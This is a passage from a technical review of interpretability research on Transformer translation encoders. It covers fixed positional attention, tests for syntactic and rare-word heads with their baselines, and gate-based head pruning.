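If positional heads only attend to a neighbouring token, a fixed rule should be able to replace them. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested this in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*. They trained models with fixed attention patterns in seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. The eighth head and the whole decoder were learned.

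Three of the fixed heads put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. Two covered the wider context to the left and right, starting two tokens away, and two covered the whole sentence with most weight near its start or end. In the left-context head, the weight at position j, counting from 0, is proportional to (j + 1)³. For the token at position 5, positions 0 to 3 get weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The largest weight always falls two tokens back, so this head would count as positional under the 90% criterion. However, that weight shrinks as the left context grows, and is only 0.18 for the token at position 21.

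The table gives BLEU for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Direction | Training pairs | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | Difference | One learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | -0.39 | 23.87 |
| German-English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | -0.38 | 30.17 |
| English-German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | -0.23 | 26.26 |
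| German-English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | -0.60 | 32.91 |
| German-English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | +2.09 | 30.22 |
| Korean-English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | +1.76 | 6.14 |
| English-Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | +1.20 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese-English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | +3.01 | 25.03 |

With 2.9 million pairs, the losses from fixing seven heads were not statistically significant. Raganato and colleagues concluded that quality doesn't degrade with 11.5 million pairs either, although the German-English model lost 0.60 BLEU. In the four small-data settings, fixed heads gained between 1.2 and 3.0 BLEU, likely because even simple positional patterns are hard to learn from little data, and fixing the heads removes the need to learn them. The patterns do contribute something, since a single learned head without them did worse in every setting (last column).

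To find out which patterns mattered, Raganato and colleagues switched them off one at a time in all encoder layers of the trained models. The previous-token head mattered most between English and German, where removing it lowered BLEU by 3.05 into German and 3.26 into English. For Vietnamese, removing the head for the wider left context lowered BLEU slightly more (2.82 and 3.09) than removing the previous-token head (2.71 and 3.04). Removing the next-token head reduced BLEU by between 1.4 and 2.2 in all four directions, and removing the current-token head had almost no effect.

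Switching off the learned head lowered scores by at most 0.78 BLEU, and it raised the Vietnamese-English score by 0.36. Raganato and colleagues then trained models in which the eighth head was also fixed, always pointing to the last token. These scored within about 0.4 BLEU of the models with one learned head, so the models translated about as well without learning any attention weights in the encoder.

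A strong decoder compensates for part of the loss, however. With a one-layer decoder, fixing seven heads lowered the German-to-English score by a significant 0.70 BLEU, and switching off the remaining learned head lowered it by another 4.05. The learned head also helped with ambiguous words. Raganato and colleagues measured this with a contrastive test, which checks whether a model gives the correct translation a higher probability than a minimally altered wrong one. With six decoder layers, accuracy on one set of ambiguous German words was 83.1% for the fully learned model and 83.4% for the model with seven fixed heads, but 81.6% once they switched off its learned head. With one decoder layer, the figures were 80.4%, 79.3% and 76.1%.

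### Hard-coding the decoder as well

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, used fixed self-attention patterns in both the encoder and the decoder, after noticing that most heads in a small trained model attend, on average, close to the current token. Such averages can be misleading. Head C in the first table has an average relative position close to 0, but its largest weight falls on the current token only 1% of the time.

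Each of the fixed heads spreads its attention in a bell curve, with weights of about 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 one token away and 0.05 two tokens away. Encoder heads centre on the previous or next token, and decoder heads on the previous or current one. Using both directions in the encoder helped. A small English-German model scored 30.3 BLEU when the lowest and highest encoder layers had heads of both kinds, but 28.1 when all the heads in those layers centred on the previous token.

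The tests of hard-coded attention covered eight settings that paired English with German, Japanese, Romanian or French, using between 197,000 and 10.5 million sentence pairs. Hard-coding changed BLEU by between +0.4 and -1.2, with the largest loss in English-French, from 40.3 to 39.1. English-Romanian fell only from 33.0 to 32.9, but removing self-attention altogether reduced it to 27.0. The fixed patterns therefore preserved nearly all of the BLEU gain from self-attention in that model.

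Decoder-encoder attention was much harder to replace. Hard-coding it as well reduced the small English-German model from 30.3 to 21.1 BLEU.

BLEU scores do not reflect some of the damage from fixed self-attention. In contrastive tests of English-to-German translation, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened as the subject and verb moved further apart. Accuracy in detecting a missing negation also fell, from 94.0% to 91.4% for a deleted "nicht" and from 91.4% to 88.3% for a deleted "kein". However, accuracy in detecting a wrongly inserted "kein" rose from 94.8% to 96.7%.

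### What replacement can establish

Both experiments support the view that positional heads attend by position. A rule that ignores the words can do what these heads appear to do, so there is no need to assume that a previous-token head selects its target by meaning or grammar.

Experiments with fixed attention patterns don't establish that a trained encoder can do without its positional heads. The patterns were fixed from the start of training, so all the models' other parameters could adapt. You, Sun and Iyyer found signs of such adaptation in the feed-forward networks. In a model with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing these networks lowered BLEU by 1.8 when self-attention was learned and by 3.2 when it was hard-coded. An encoder trained with learned attention has not adapted in this way and may depend heavily on a previous-token head.

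An encoder with eight fixed heads per layer can't have a syntactic or rare-word head, because its attention weights depend only on position. In the experiments, such encoders still came close to the fully learned models between English and German and beat them on Vietnamese. A syntactic or rare-word head may be useful to the model that learned it, but these BLEU scores give little reason to think that good translation requires one.

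## Testing for syntactic heads

Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a head that always attends to the next token will link many adjectives to their nouns without tracking grammar. A test for syntactic heads therefore needs a grammatical analysis of every sentence and an estimate of how often attending at a fixed distance would pick out the right word.

### Head accuracy and the positional baseline

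Voita and colleagues parsed the 50,000 held-out English sentences with CoreNLP's automatic parser and picked out the pairs of words in one of the four relations (subject, object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier). For each pair, they checked whether the attention head's largest weight from one word fell on the other, ignoring the end-of-sentence token.

The share of pairs for which it does is the head's accuracy. Each relation gets two scores, one per direction. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, apply the same measure to BERT. It can be written as

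$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\big[\,w_{ij}=\max_{k}w_{ik}\,\big]$$

Here P is the set of word pairs (i, j) that have the relation in the chosen direction, and w_ik is the weight the head gives word k when it updates word i. The bracket equals 1 if the largest weight falls on word j and 0 otherwise. The calculation includes only words that have the relation, so a head's accuracy from verbs to objects doesn't depend on where it attends from adjectives or from verbs without an object.

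The positional baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common relative position for the relation, so no purely positional head can beat it. The baseline is the same in both directions, because if a subject is one place before its verb, the verb is one place after the subject. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation is "at least 10% higher" than this baseline.

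### One sentence worked through

The sentence "She often reads old books" contains all four relations, so it gives eight pairs to check. In an invented head, the largest weights go from "She", "often" and "books" to "reads", and from "reads" and "old" to "books". The baseline in this example uses the assumption that subjects and adverbs most often stand one place before the verb, objects two places after it, and adjectives one place before the noun.

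| Direction | Pair to find | Head attends to | Hit? | Fixed-distance guess | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | reads → She | books | No | often | No |
| Subject to verb | She → reads | reads | Yes | often | No |
| Verb to object | reads → books | books | Yes | books | Yes |
| Object to verb | books → reads | reads | Yes | reads | Yes |
| Noun to adjective | books → old | reads | No | old | Yes |
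| Adjective to noun | old → books | books | Yes | books | Yes |
| Verb to adverb | reads → often | books | No | often | Yes |
| Adverb to verb | often → reads | reads | Yes | reads | Yes |

The head does better than the guess only from subject to verb, where the adverb separates the two words. A full test counts how often each is right over many sentences. Suppose a sample has 10,000 subjects. If the head's largest weight falls on the verb for 5,200 of them and the fixed-distance guess is right for 3,500, the head scores 52% against a baseline of 35%.

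The table also shows a limit of the measure. "Reads" has a subject, an object and an adverb, but its largest weight can fall on only one of them. Similarly, in "old dusty books", both adjectives can give their largest weight to the noun, but the noun can give its largest weight to only one adjective, so no head can score more than 50% from noun to adjective in this phrase. Scores from governor to dependent therefore have a lower ceiling than scores in the opposite direction, so the two are not fully comparable.

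### Results for English-Russian

Voita and colleagues reported the accuracy of the best head for each relation and direction in each of their two English-Russian models. The differences and relative gains in this table are calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Direction | WMT: head / baseline | Points | Relative gain | Subtitles: head / baseline | Points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
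| Verb to subject | 45 / 35 | 10 | 29% | 77 / 45 | 32 | 71% |
| Subject to verb | 52 / 35 | 17 | 49% | 70 / 45 | 25 | 56% |
| Verb to object | 78 / 41 | 37 | 90% | 61 / 46 | 15 | 33% |
| Object to verb | 73 / 41 | 32 | 78% | 84 / 46 | 38 | 83% |
| Noun to adjective | 74 / 72 | 2 | 3% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Adjective to noun | 82 / 72 | 10 | 14% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Verb to adverb | 48 / 46 | 2 | 4% | 38 / 33 | 5 | 15% |
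| Adverb to verb | 52 / 46 | 6 | 13% | 42 / 33 | 9 | 27% |

The evidence is strongest for objects. From verb to object on WMT, 41% of objects are at the most common distance. Even if the head found all of these, it must also have found at least 37 of every 59 objects at other distances (63%), which it could not do by attending at a fixed distance. From verb to subject on WMT, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10 out of 65 (15%).

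Adjectives are a poor test case in English because they nearly always stand next to their nouns. In the subtitles, a head that only attended to the next token could score 80% from adjective to noun, and the best head scored 81%. Accuracy on just the pairs at unusual distances would help distinguish a syntactic head from a positional one, so it would be useful to report in any repeat of the test.

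Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, suspect that English results in general could partly reflect such local patterns, because English word order is rigid. The positional baseline only partly guards against this, since it covers one distance at a time. A head that attended to the next token but skipped "the" and "a" would beat the baseline for objects by following a rule much simpler than grammar.

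### Two readings of "10% higher"

The threshold can mean 10 percentage points or a relative gain of 10%. On the rounded figures, 9 of the 16 entries pass under the first meaning and 12 under the second. The three entries that change are adverb to verb on WMT and both directions between adverb and verb in the subtitles. Whether these models have any syntactic head for adverbs therefore depends on which meaning is used.

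Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The margins for verb to subject and adjective to noun on WMT are 10 points in the table, but the unrounded margins could be between 9 and 11, so the count under the stricter reading could be as low as 7.

The relative reading is easier to satisfy when the baseline is low. A head needs 36.3% to pass with a baseline of 33%, a margin of 3.3 points, but it needs 88% with a baseline of 80%, a margin of 8 points. Reporting both the accuracy and the baseline avoids this problem because readers can apply whichever threshold they prefer.

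### Verbs and their subjects

The best verb-to-subject head scored 45% on WMT and 77% on the subtitles. Part of the gap comes from the text, since the baseline also rose, from 35% to 45%, but the head's margin over the baseline still grew from 10 points to 32.

Voita and colleagues suggest that grammatical person is the reason. In the WMT data, about 6% of subjects are in the first person ("I", "we"), 3% in the second ("you") and 91% in the third. In the subtitles, the shares are 32%, 21% and 47%. Russian present-tense verbs change their endings with the person of the subject. A model that always used the third person would be right for nine out of ten WMT subjects but fewer than half of those in the subtitles, so checking the subject can improve its subtitle translations more.

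The direction of the change fits this explanation. When a verb attends to its subject, information about the subject enters the verb's vector, where it could help the decoder choose an ending. The margin for subjects attending to their verbs grew much less, from 17 points to 25.

However, other differences could produce the same result. First- and second-person subjects are almost always pronouns, so pronouns make up at least 53% of the subtitle subjects, and "I" and "you" may be easier for a head to recognise than long noun phrases. Subtitle sentences are also a third as long, which leaves fewer wrong words to attend to, and the subtitle model had more than twice as much training data. Person also doesn't explain why verb-to-object accuracy fell from 78% to 61%. Voita and colleagues left a proper analysis to future work. Running both models on the same third-person sentences would be a good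 start, because any remaining gap would come from the models, not the text.

They also drew no strong conclusion about the effect of target-language morphology, although the relations that matter most for Russian, German and French word forms were among those the heads tracked most accurately. Later in the paper, they wrote more firmly that heads are more likely to track relations that require complex agreement in the target language. Their evidence was the subject result, but the target language was Russian in both models, and only the text varied.

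### Trees from a single head

Another test looks for the structure of the whole sentence. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models to translate English into seven languages, using between 206,000 and 51 million sentence pairs. They treated each head's weights as a network linking every word to every other with some strength. They then used an algorithm to find the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the largest total weight that joins all the words into one tree.

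The weights don't indicate which word is the root of the tree, so Raganato and Tiedemann supplied the correct one. They scored each tree by the share of words attached to the right governor, using 1,000 English sentences with reference trees.

| Source of the tree | Correct attachments |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.1% |
| Left-branching chain | 10.4% |
| Right-branching chain | 35.1% |
| Best single head (English-Chinese, fourth layer) | 38.9% |
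| Supervised parser | 88.2% |

Both chains join each word to the next, and the right-branching chain does well because so many English relations hold between neighbouring words. Of the 336 heads in the seven models, 16 beat the right-branching chain, 15 of them by no more than 1 point. No head in the Turkish or Estonian models, which had the least training data, beat it.

Four more heads scored between 35.03% and 35.08%, almost exactly the same as the chain. They are probably positional heads that produce the chain. Raganato and Tiedemann observed that the higher-scoring trees tended to link each word to the next.

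Heads in BERT show the same contrast between single relations and whole trees. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found a head that identified objects with 86.4% accuracy, against a positional baseline of 40.5%. Yet the best trees from single heads were only slightly better than a right-branching chain, even though the tree algorithm started from the correct root and the chain did not. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences. The method matters here too. Ravishankar and colleagues combined the weights in both directions and ignored the direction of the links, and reached 47% for English with multilingual BERT, against 36% for linking neighbours.

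### Phrases from many heads

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, looked for phrases instead of links between words. About two thirds of the heads in their translation encoders had stretches of consecutive tokens that all attended to the same token. These stretches often resembled phrases, such as a noun with its article or a clause between two commas.

To measure the resemblance, they built a constituency tree for each sentence, which divides it into phrases and each phrase into smaller phrases. The procedure has four steps:

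1. Keep only the largest weight for each token and set the rest to zero.
2. Treat each stretch of tokens that attend to the same token as a candidate phrase, and score it by its average weight.
3. Add up the scores of identical candidates across all 96 heads, and rescale them so that short phrases don't dominate just because they are common.
4. Search for the tree of nested phrases with the best overall score.

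They compared the results with trees from an automatic parser for English, German and French. They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of extracted phrases that are consistent with the parser's tree and the share of the parser's phrases that are consistent with the extracted tree.

| Source language | Balanced tree | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder, by target language |
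|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.8% | 22.3% | 32.8% (German), 32.6% (French) |
| German | 34.8% | 29.3% | 42.6% (English), 43.6% (French) |
| French | 31.3% | 25.3% | 41.9% (English), 44.2% (German) |

The trained encoders scored 6 to 13 points above the better of two balanced trees, which divide a sentence without regard to its words. They scored 10 to 19 points above the same network with random weights, so the phrase-like patterns come from training, not the architecture.

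The scoring is lenient, however, because a phrase counts as consistent unless it overlaps with one of the parser's phrases without either containing the other. Suppose the parser marks "reads old books" and "old books" as phrases in the example sentence. The candidate "often reads" is rejected because it joins "often" to only part of "reads old books". The candidate "She often" is accepted, even though the parser has no such phrase. A flatter tree has fewer phrases for a candidate to conflict with, and Mareček and Rosa attribute the lower English scores mostly to their English parser's more deeply nested trees.

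### Why the share of syntactic heads varies

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, collected the share of heads that each of these studies counted as syntactic. The shares seem contradictory because the studies used different criteria for counting a head.

| Study | Requirement for a syntactic head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Raganato and Tiedemann | Its tree for the whole sentence beats the right-branching chain | 0-8% |
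| Voita and colleagues | It beats the positional baseline by 10% for one of the tested relations | 15-19% |
| Mareček and Rosa | It belongs to the combination of heads that gives the best phrase trees | 19-33% |

A head can easily pass the relation test and still fail the tree test. Suppose a head links every object to its verb but attends at random from all other words. If one word in 20 is an object, the head attaches those 5% correctly and about a tenth of the rest by chance, for a total of about 15%. This is less than half the score of the right-branching chain.

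The share from Mareček and Rosa has a different weakness. They added heads one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the trees most, and kept the best combination. This search would return a combination even if no head followed grammar. They also chose the heads using 100 of the 1,000 final evaluation sentences, and they warn that the gains of 3 to 10 F1 points are probably somewhat inflated.

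The tests also place syntactic heads in different layers. On average, 36% of the heads in Mareček and Rosa's best combinations came from the first layer, where many heads attend to the same token or a neighbouring one. Voita and colleagues found syntactic heads in every encoder layer except the first. A reported percentage of syntactic heads therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

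### Choosing the best of 48 heads

With 48 heads and eight combinations of relation and direction, the test produces 384 accuracies for each model. The results table lists only the highest for each combination, and the highest of many measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

How much the best head's score overstates its true accuracy depends on the sample size. Suppose all 48 heads had a true accuracy of 35%, equal to the baseline, and their scores differed only by chance. On 100 verb-subject pairs, the best head would score about 46% on average and pass the 10% threshold under either reading. On 10,000 pairs, it would score about 36%. A set of 50,000 sentences contains tens of thousands of subjects, so chance can't explain margins of 10 points or more on WMT, though it could explain a 1-point margin in a smaller sample.

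The standard solution is to choose the heads on one set of sentences and measure their accuracy on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose BERT heads for English on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament, then tested them on news and Wikipedia sentences. For every relation, a single head beat the positional baseline in at least one direction. From object to verb, for example, the head scored 84.9% and the baseline 39.2%. BERT is a language model, but the same check would be easy to run on a translation encoder.

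Looking only at the best head can also understate what an encoder tracks. In BERT, Limisiewicz and colleagues found one head that linked adjectives to nouns up to two places away and another that did so at longer distances. Averaging the weights of up to four heads raised verb-to-subject accuracy from 62.7% to 76.0%. On WMT, where verb-to-subject accuracy was 45%, different heads could also be covering different distances. Breaking down each head's accuracy by distance would show whether they are.

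### Parser errors and split words

Head accuracy measures agreement with the CoreNLP parser, which makes mistakes. If the parser identifies 90% of objects correctly, a head that always attends to the true object will score only around 90%. Parser errors can also raise a head's score, because when a sentence misleads both in the same way, the head's mistake counts as correct. Checking a few hundred sentences by hand would show how large the two effects are.

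Even a perfect parser follows conventions that a model's attention need not match. In "cat is an animal", the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme makes "cat" a dependent of "animal", not of "is", so a head that links "cat" with "is" gets no credit. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed this convention and two others to match what they saw in BERT's attention. The changes raised the four-head accuracy for verb-to-subject relations from 70.1% to 76.0%.

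Words that the model splits into several tokens cause a further difficulty, since the parser works with whole words. Voita and colleagues don't describe how they matched the two, and the choice can decide whether a head scores a hit. Take "She admires vinegrowers", with the last word split into three tokens and these invented weights from the verb:

| | She | admires | vin- | e- | growers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
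| Weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The largest single weight falls on "She", so the head misses the object. If the tester first sums the weights of the three pieces, "vinegrowers" gets 0.60 and the head finds it. Ravishankar and colleagues sum the weights this way when a split word receives attention, and average over its pieces when the split word attends. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided the problem by giving their models a vocabulary of 100,000 whole words, which somewhat reduced translation quality.

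Splitting words can also affect the baseline. An object two words after its verb may be four tokens away if the word between them is split into three pieces. Counting distances in tokens therefore spreads the relation over more positions and lowers the baseline, which makes every head look better by comparison.

### Comparing with simpler explanations

Voita and colleagues didn't run their relation test on an untrained encoder. Htut and colleagues did so for BERT, using 384 heads with random weights. The best head scored 16.8% on subjects and 12.9% on objects, far below the positional baselines of about 40%. Picking the best of several hundred heads is therefore not enough to produce a high score. Mareček and Rosa's phrase trees support the same conclusion for translation encoders.

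An untrained model is a weak comparison, though, because its heads have learned nothing. A stricter comparison is with simple rules that a trained head could have learned instead of a syntactic role, such as "attend to the nearest noun on the right". In "She often reads old books", a head following this rule would attend to "books" from both "reads" and "old", so it could score well on both verb-to-object and adjective-to-noun relations without distinguishing them.

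Some heads seem to track more than one syntactic relation. In multilingual BERT, Limisiewicz and colleagues found heads that linked adjectives, auxiliary verbs and determiners to the main word of their phrase. Calling such a head an "adjective head" would be misleading, even if its accuracy on adjectives were excellent.

A tester can distinguish an object head from a nearest-noun head by using sentences in which the object is not the nearest noun. In "She reads children's books", the nearest noun after the verb is "children's", but the object is "books". If a head attends from the verb to the object in most such sentences, that is much stronger evidence that it tracks objects than outperforming a fixed-distance baseline.

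## Testing for the rare-word head

The test for a rare-word head needs no grammatical analysis, only a count of how often each token occurs in the training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens in the vocabulary by training frequency.
2. Find the rarest token in each test sentence, and discard the sentence if this token is among the 500 most frequent in the vocabulary.
3. For every token that the head updates, find the token that receives the largest weight.
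4. Count how often this is the rarest token in the sentence, and how often it is one of the two rarest.

Step 2 removes sentences like "What do you want?", in which even the rarest token is common. The cutoff of 500 is arbitrary, so it is worth checking whether the result holds at other values.

The table applies the test to one sentence, with invented frequency ranks and an invented head.

| Token | Frequency rank | Largest weight falls on | Rarest? | One of the two rarest? |
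|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 60 | reads | Yes | Yes |
| often | 700 | reads | Yes | Yes |
| reads | 6,100 | books | No | Yes |
| old | 400 | reads | Yes | Yes |
| books | 2,300 | old | No | No |

The rarest token is "reads" and the second rarest is "books", so the head scores 60% on the stricter count and 80% on the looser one.

The test finds rare tokens, which are not always parts of rare words. If byte-pair encoding splits "vinegrowers" into three fairly common pieces, a token from another word may be the rarest in the sentence. An unusual name can also contain the two rarest tokens, and the head then scores on the looser count by finding a single word.

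### The 2019 figures and the missing chance level

Voita and colleagues found one rare-word head in the first layer of each of their four models, and it ranked far above the other seven heads in that layer by LRP. They gave no chance level for its rare-word scores, but the average sentence length allows a rough estimate. A head that chose at random among eight tokens would pick one of the two rarest 25% of the time.

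| Text | Average length | Rarest token: head / chance | One of the two rarest: head / chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 8 tokens | 66% / 12.5% | 83% / 25% |
| WMT | 24 tokens | not reported / 4% | over 50% / 8% |

The WMT score is lower than the subtitle score, but it is at least six times the chance level, while the subtitle score is about three times. The subtitle figures also suggest that the head favours rare tokens in general, not just the rarest one. When its largest weight is not on the rarest token, it is on the second rarest in half the cases (17 of 34), whereas a random choice among the other seven tokens would pick it one time in seven.

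These chance levels treat every sentence as having the average length. Whether that matters depends on whether the scores count each updated token once or each sentence once, which the 2019 paper doesn't specify. Suppose one sentence has 4 tokens and another has 12, for an average of 8. A random head scores 2 hits in each. Counting by token gives 4 out of 16, or 25%, the same as for a sentence of average length. Counting by sentence gives the average of 50% and 17%, or 33%. The filter in step 2 probably lowers the chance level, because short sentences are more likely to contain only common tokens and drop out. Neither correction is large enough to explain scores of 83% and over 50%.

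Random choice is a weak comparison. The rarest tokens in a sentence are usually nouns, verbs or names, so a head that only avoided words like "the" and "of" would often pick them. If an eight-token subtitle has three such content words, a head choosing among them at random would find the rarest 33% of the time and one of the two rarest 67% of the time. The real head still does better, but its lead in finding one of the two rarest shrinks from 58 points to 16. A careful test would count only sentences with several content words and check whether the head prefers the rarest of them.

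The rare-word head's score can also be compared with those of other heads. In *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a weaker rare-word head in the encoder of a multilingual model, while every decoder self-attention and decoder-encoder head pointed to the two rarest words less than 10% of the time. The other seven heads in the same encoder layer would be a better comparison because they receive the same input vectors.

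### A largest weight that may be small

The rare-word head has low confidence, so its largest weight is usually a small share of its attention. The label may therefore describe only a slight preference for rare words, with most of the head's attention going to other words.

Low confidence can also have less damaging causes. Confidence is averaged over all sentences, including those without a rare token, where the head may spread its attention evenly. If a rare word is split into several tokens, each may receive only a modest weight. The head might also give much of its attention to the end-of-sentence token, which the measure excludes. To tell these causes apart, a tester could add up the weights on all pieces of the rarest word, using only sentences that pass the filter, and report the total alongside the hit rate.

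A head with diffuse attention can still affect the translation. If most tokens in a sentence attend to the same rare token, even weakly, the head adds a similar vector to all of them, which would give the whole sentence a common signal from the first layer onwards.

Heads that attend to punctuation or the end-of-sentence token can show a similar pattern, in which many tokens attend to the same one, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues cite Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that decoder-encoder attention often goes to uninformative source words, which balances the influence of the source against that of the translation so far. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* mentions models that put most of their decoder-encoder attention on such tokens while producing fluent text unrelated to the source, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

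A large attention weight on a start-of-text token or punctuation mark may contribute little to a head's output. In a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, the value vector of the start-of-text token is 19.4 times shorter than average, so a weight of 0.9 on that token adds about as much as a weight of 0.05 on an ordinary one. The rare-word head, by contrast, has small weights but high relevance. The frequency test also separates rare-word heads from heads that attend mainly to punctuation, since punctuation marks are among the most common tokens.

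### Three explanations

A first-layer head receives only the token vectors and position vectors, since no earlier layer has mixed in any context. It must therefore detect rarity from the token vectors. The proposed explanations differ on why a trained model would have such a head.

**Rare words signal the topic.** "Vineyard" is a better clue to a sentence's topic than "the" is. If every token receives that clue early, later layers could use it to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. This explanation is plausible and fits the head's high relevance, but no experiment on a translation encoder has tested it directly.

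**The model memorises sentences by their rarest token.** In a training set of 2.5 million sentences, a token that occurs 50 times narrows the possibilities to at most 50 sentences. A model that has seen those sentences repeatedly could use the token to recall their translations. This would lower the training loss without helping on new text.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) came closest to testing for a rare-word head in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They measured a token's influence in a given layer by how much the other tokens' vectors changed when those tokens could not attend to it in that layer. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder.

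The influence of rare words was not extreme in the lower layers of a masked language model, which learns to fill in words that have been hidden or replaced. Voita, Sennrich and Titov suspected that this training discourages a model from relying too heavily on individual tokens before it has processed their context. To test this, they trained a translation model in which each input token had a 10% chance of being swapped for a random one. The extreme influence disappeared, and they concluded that the rare-word head is "likely due to overfitting".

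Their result does not distinguish memorisation from topic identification. If the replacements are drawn uniformly from a 32,000-token vocabulary, more than 98% of them lie outside the 500 most frequent tokens. A 24-token sentence has a 92% chance of containing at least one replacement, so its rarest token will often be a random one. Attending to the rarest token then becomes less useful for any purpose, including identifying the topic. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* reports that random replacement also teaches models to use a wider context. In addition, the experiment measured the influence of tokens, not the head's attention.

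Two other observations are hard to explain by simple overfitting. Voita, Sennrich and Titov report that their findings held for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, although memorisation should become harder as the data grows. Their charts show only models trained on 5.8 million pairs, so the effect could still have weakened with more data. The multilingual model that Zhang and colleagues studied also had a rare-word head, yet its validation loss fell throughout training, so it showed no overall sign of overfitting. It could still have memorised some sentences while improving on new ones.

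**Rare tokens may attract attention because their vectors are distinctive.** Training adjusts a token's vector mostly when the token occurs, so rare tokens receive far fewer updates. For a language model trained on 200 billion tokens, *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the training signal for the rarest group of tokens is about a millionth of that for the most common group. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that changing rare words shifts the embedding space more than changing common ones. Attention to rare tokens could therefore be a by-product of how training shapes their vectors, and might not improve the translation.

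The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores of its first layer into parts. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector b to every query, so the score between token i and token j, before scaling, is

$$(x_iW^Q+b)(x_jW^K)^T=x_iW^Q(x_jW^K)^T+b\,(x_jW^K)^T$$

The last term depends only on token j, the one that receives attention, so it is the same for every token i that the head updates. Kamoda and colleagues calculated the part of this term that comes from token j's own vector and compared it with the token's frequency. The rank correlation was -0.68 for one head and -0.31 for another, so rarer tokens tended to score higher.

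A translation encoder could do the same without a constant in its queries if all its token vectors share a common component m, because mW^Q would then have the same role as b. But nobody has shown that the rare-word head works this way, and the correlation in GPT-2 doesn't show whether the preference helps the model.

Vector length alone is unlikely to be the general cause of the preference for rare tokens. *TIDE* reports that the vectors of rare tokens shrink during training while those of common tokens grow, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's longest output vectors belong to rare tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2 still prefers rare tokens even though normalisation makes its token vectors almost equal in length before the first attention layer. The standard translation encoder has no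 normalisation before that layer, so length could matter more there. Even so, a longer key doesn't always attract more attention, because it makes negative scores more negative as well as positive scores more positive.

### A test that would separate them

The explanations imply different results when the head can no longer attend to rare tokens. In a trained model, a tester could move the head's attention weight from the two rarest tokens to the rest of the sentence and measure the loss on the reference translations. The test needs two sets of sentences, one from the training data and one from outside it, matched for length and token rarity.

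| Explanation | Effect on training sentences | Effect on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Loss rises | Loss rises by a similar amount |
| Memorisation | Loss rises | Loss hardly changes |
| By-product of distinctive vectors | Loss hardly changes | Loss hardly changes |

A mixed result is possible, since a head could help the model both track the topic of new sentences and recall old ones. A model might also come to depend on attention that began as a by-product, and then the loss would rise on both sets. Comparing equally rare words would help, because a head that tracks topic should attend more to "vineyard" than to "nonetheless", which could appear in a sentence about anything.

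The random replacement experiment would also be worth repeating with replacements drawn in proportion to their frequency, and with the head's own attention measured. Most replacements would then be common words, so the rarest token in a sentence would usually be one from the original text. If the head disappeared when replacements were drawn evenly but remained when they were drawn by frequency, it probably disappeared because rare tokens had become unreliable, rather than because the model had stopped memorising.

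## Checking importance by removing heads

A head can meet every criterion for a role even if the translation doesn't depend on it. The most direct way to check whether it does is to remove heads and measure how much worse the translations become. Ablation switches off a head in a trained model and changes nothing else, so it shows whether that model relies on the head. Pruning removes heads permanently, usually with further training, so it shows whether a model can learn to do without them.

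Results from two 2019 studies seem to conflict on how many heads can be removed from a translation model without much loss of quality. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of their model's heads before quality dropped sharply. The difference is probably mostly due to how the two groups removed the heads.

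### One gate per head

Voita and colleagues multiply the output of each head by a single number g, called a gate, before the layer combines the heads:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Concat}(g_1\,\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,g_8\,\mathrm{head}_8)\,W^O$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The gate is the same as the mask in the gradient score, except that training sets its value. It doesn't depend on the input, so a head is on or off for all sentences.

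The aim is to close as many gates as possible while keeping the translations good. The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, known as the L0 norm:

$$L_0(g_1,\dots,g_h)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(1-[[g_i=0]]\big)$$

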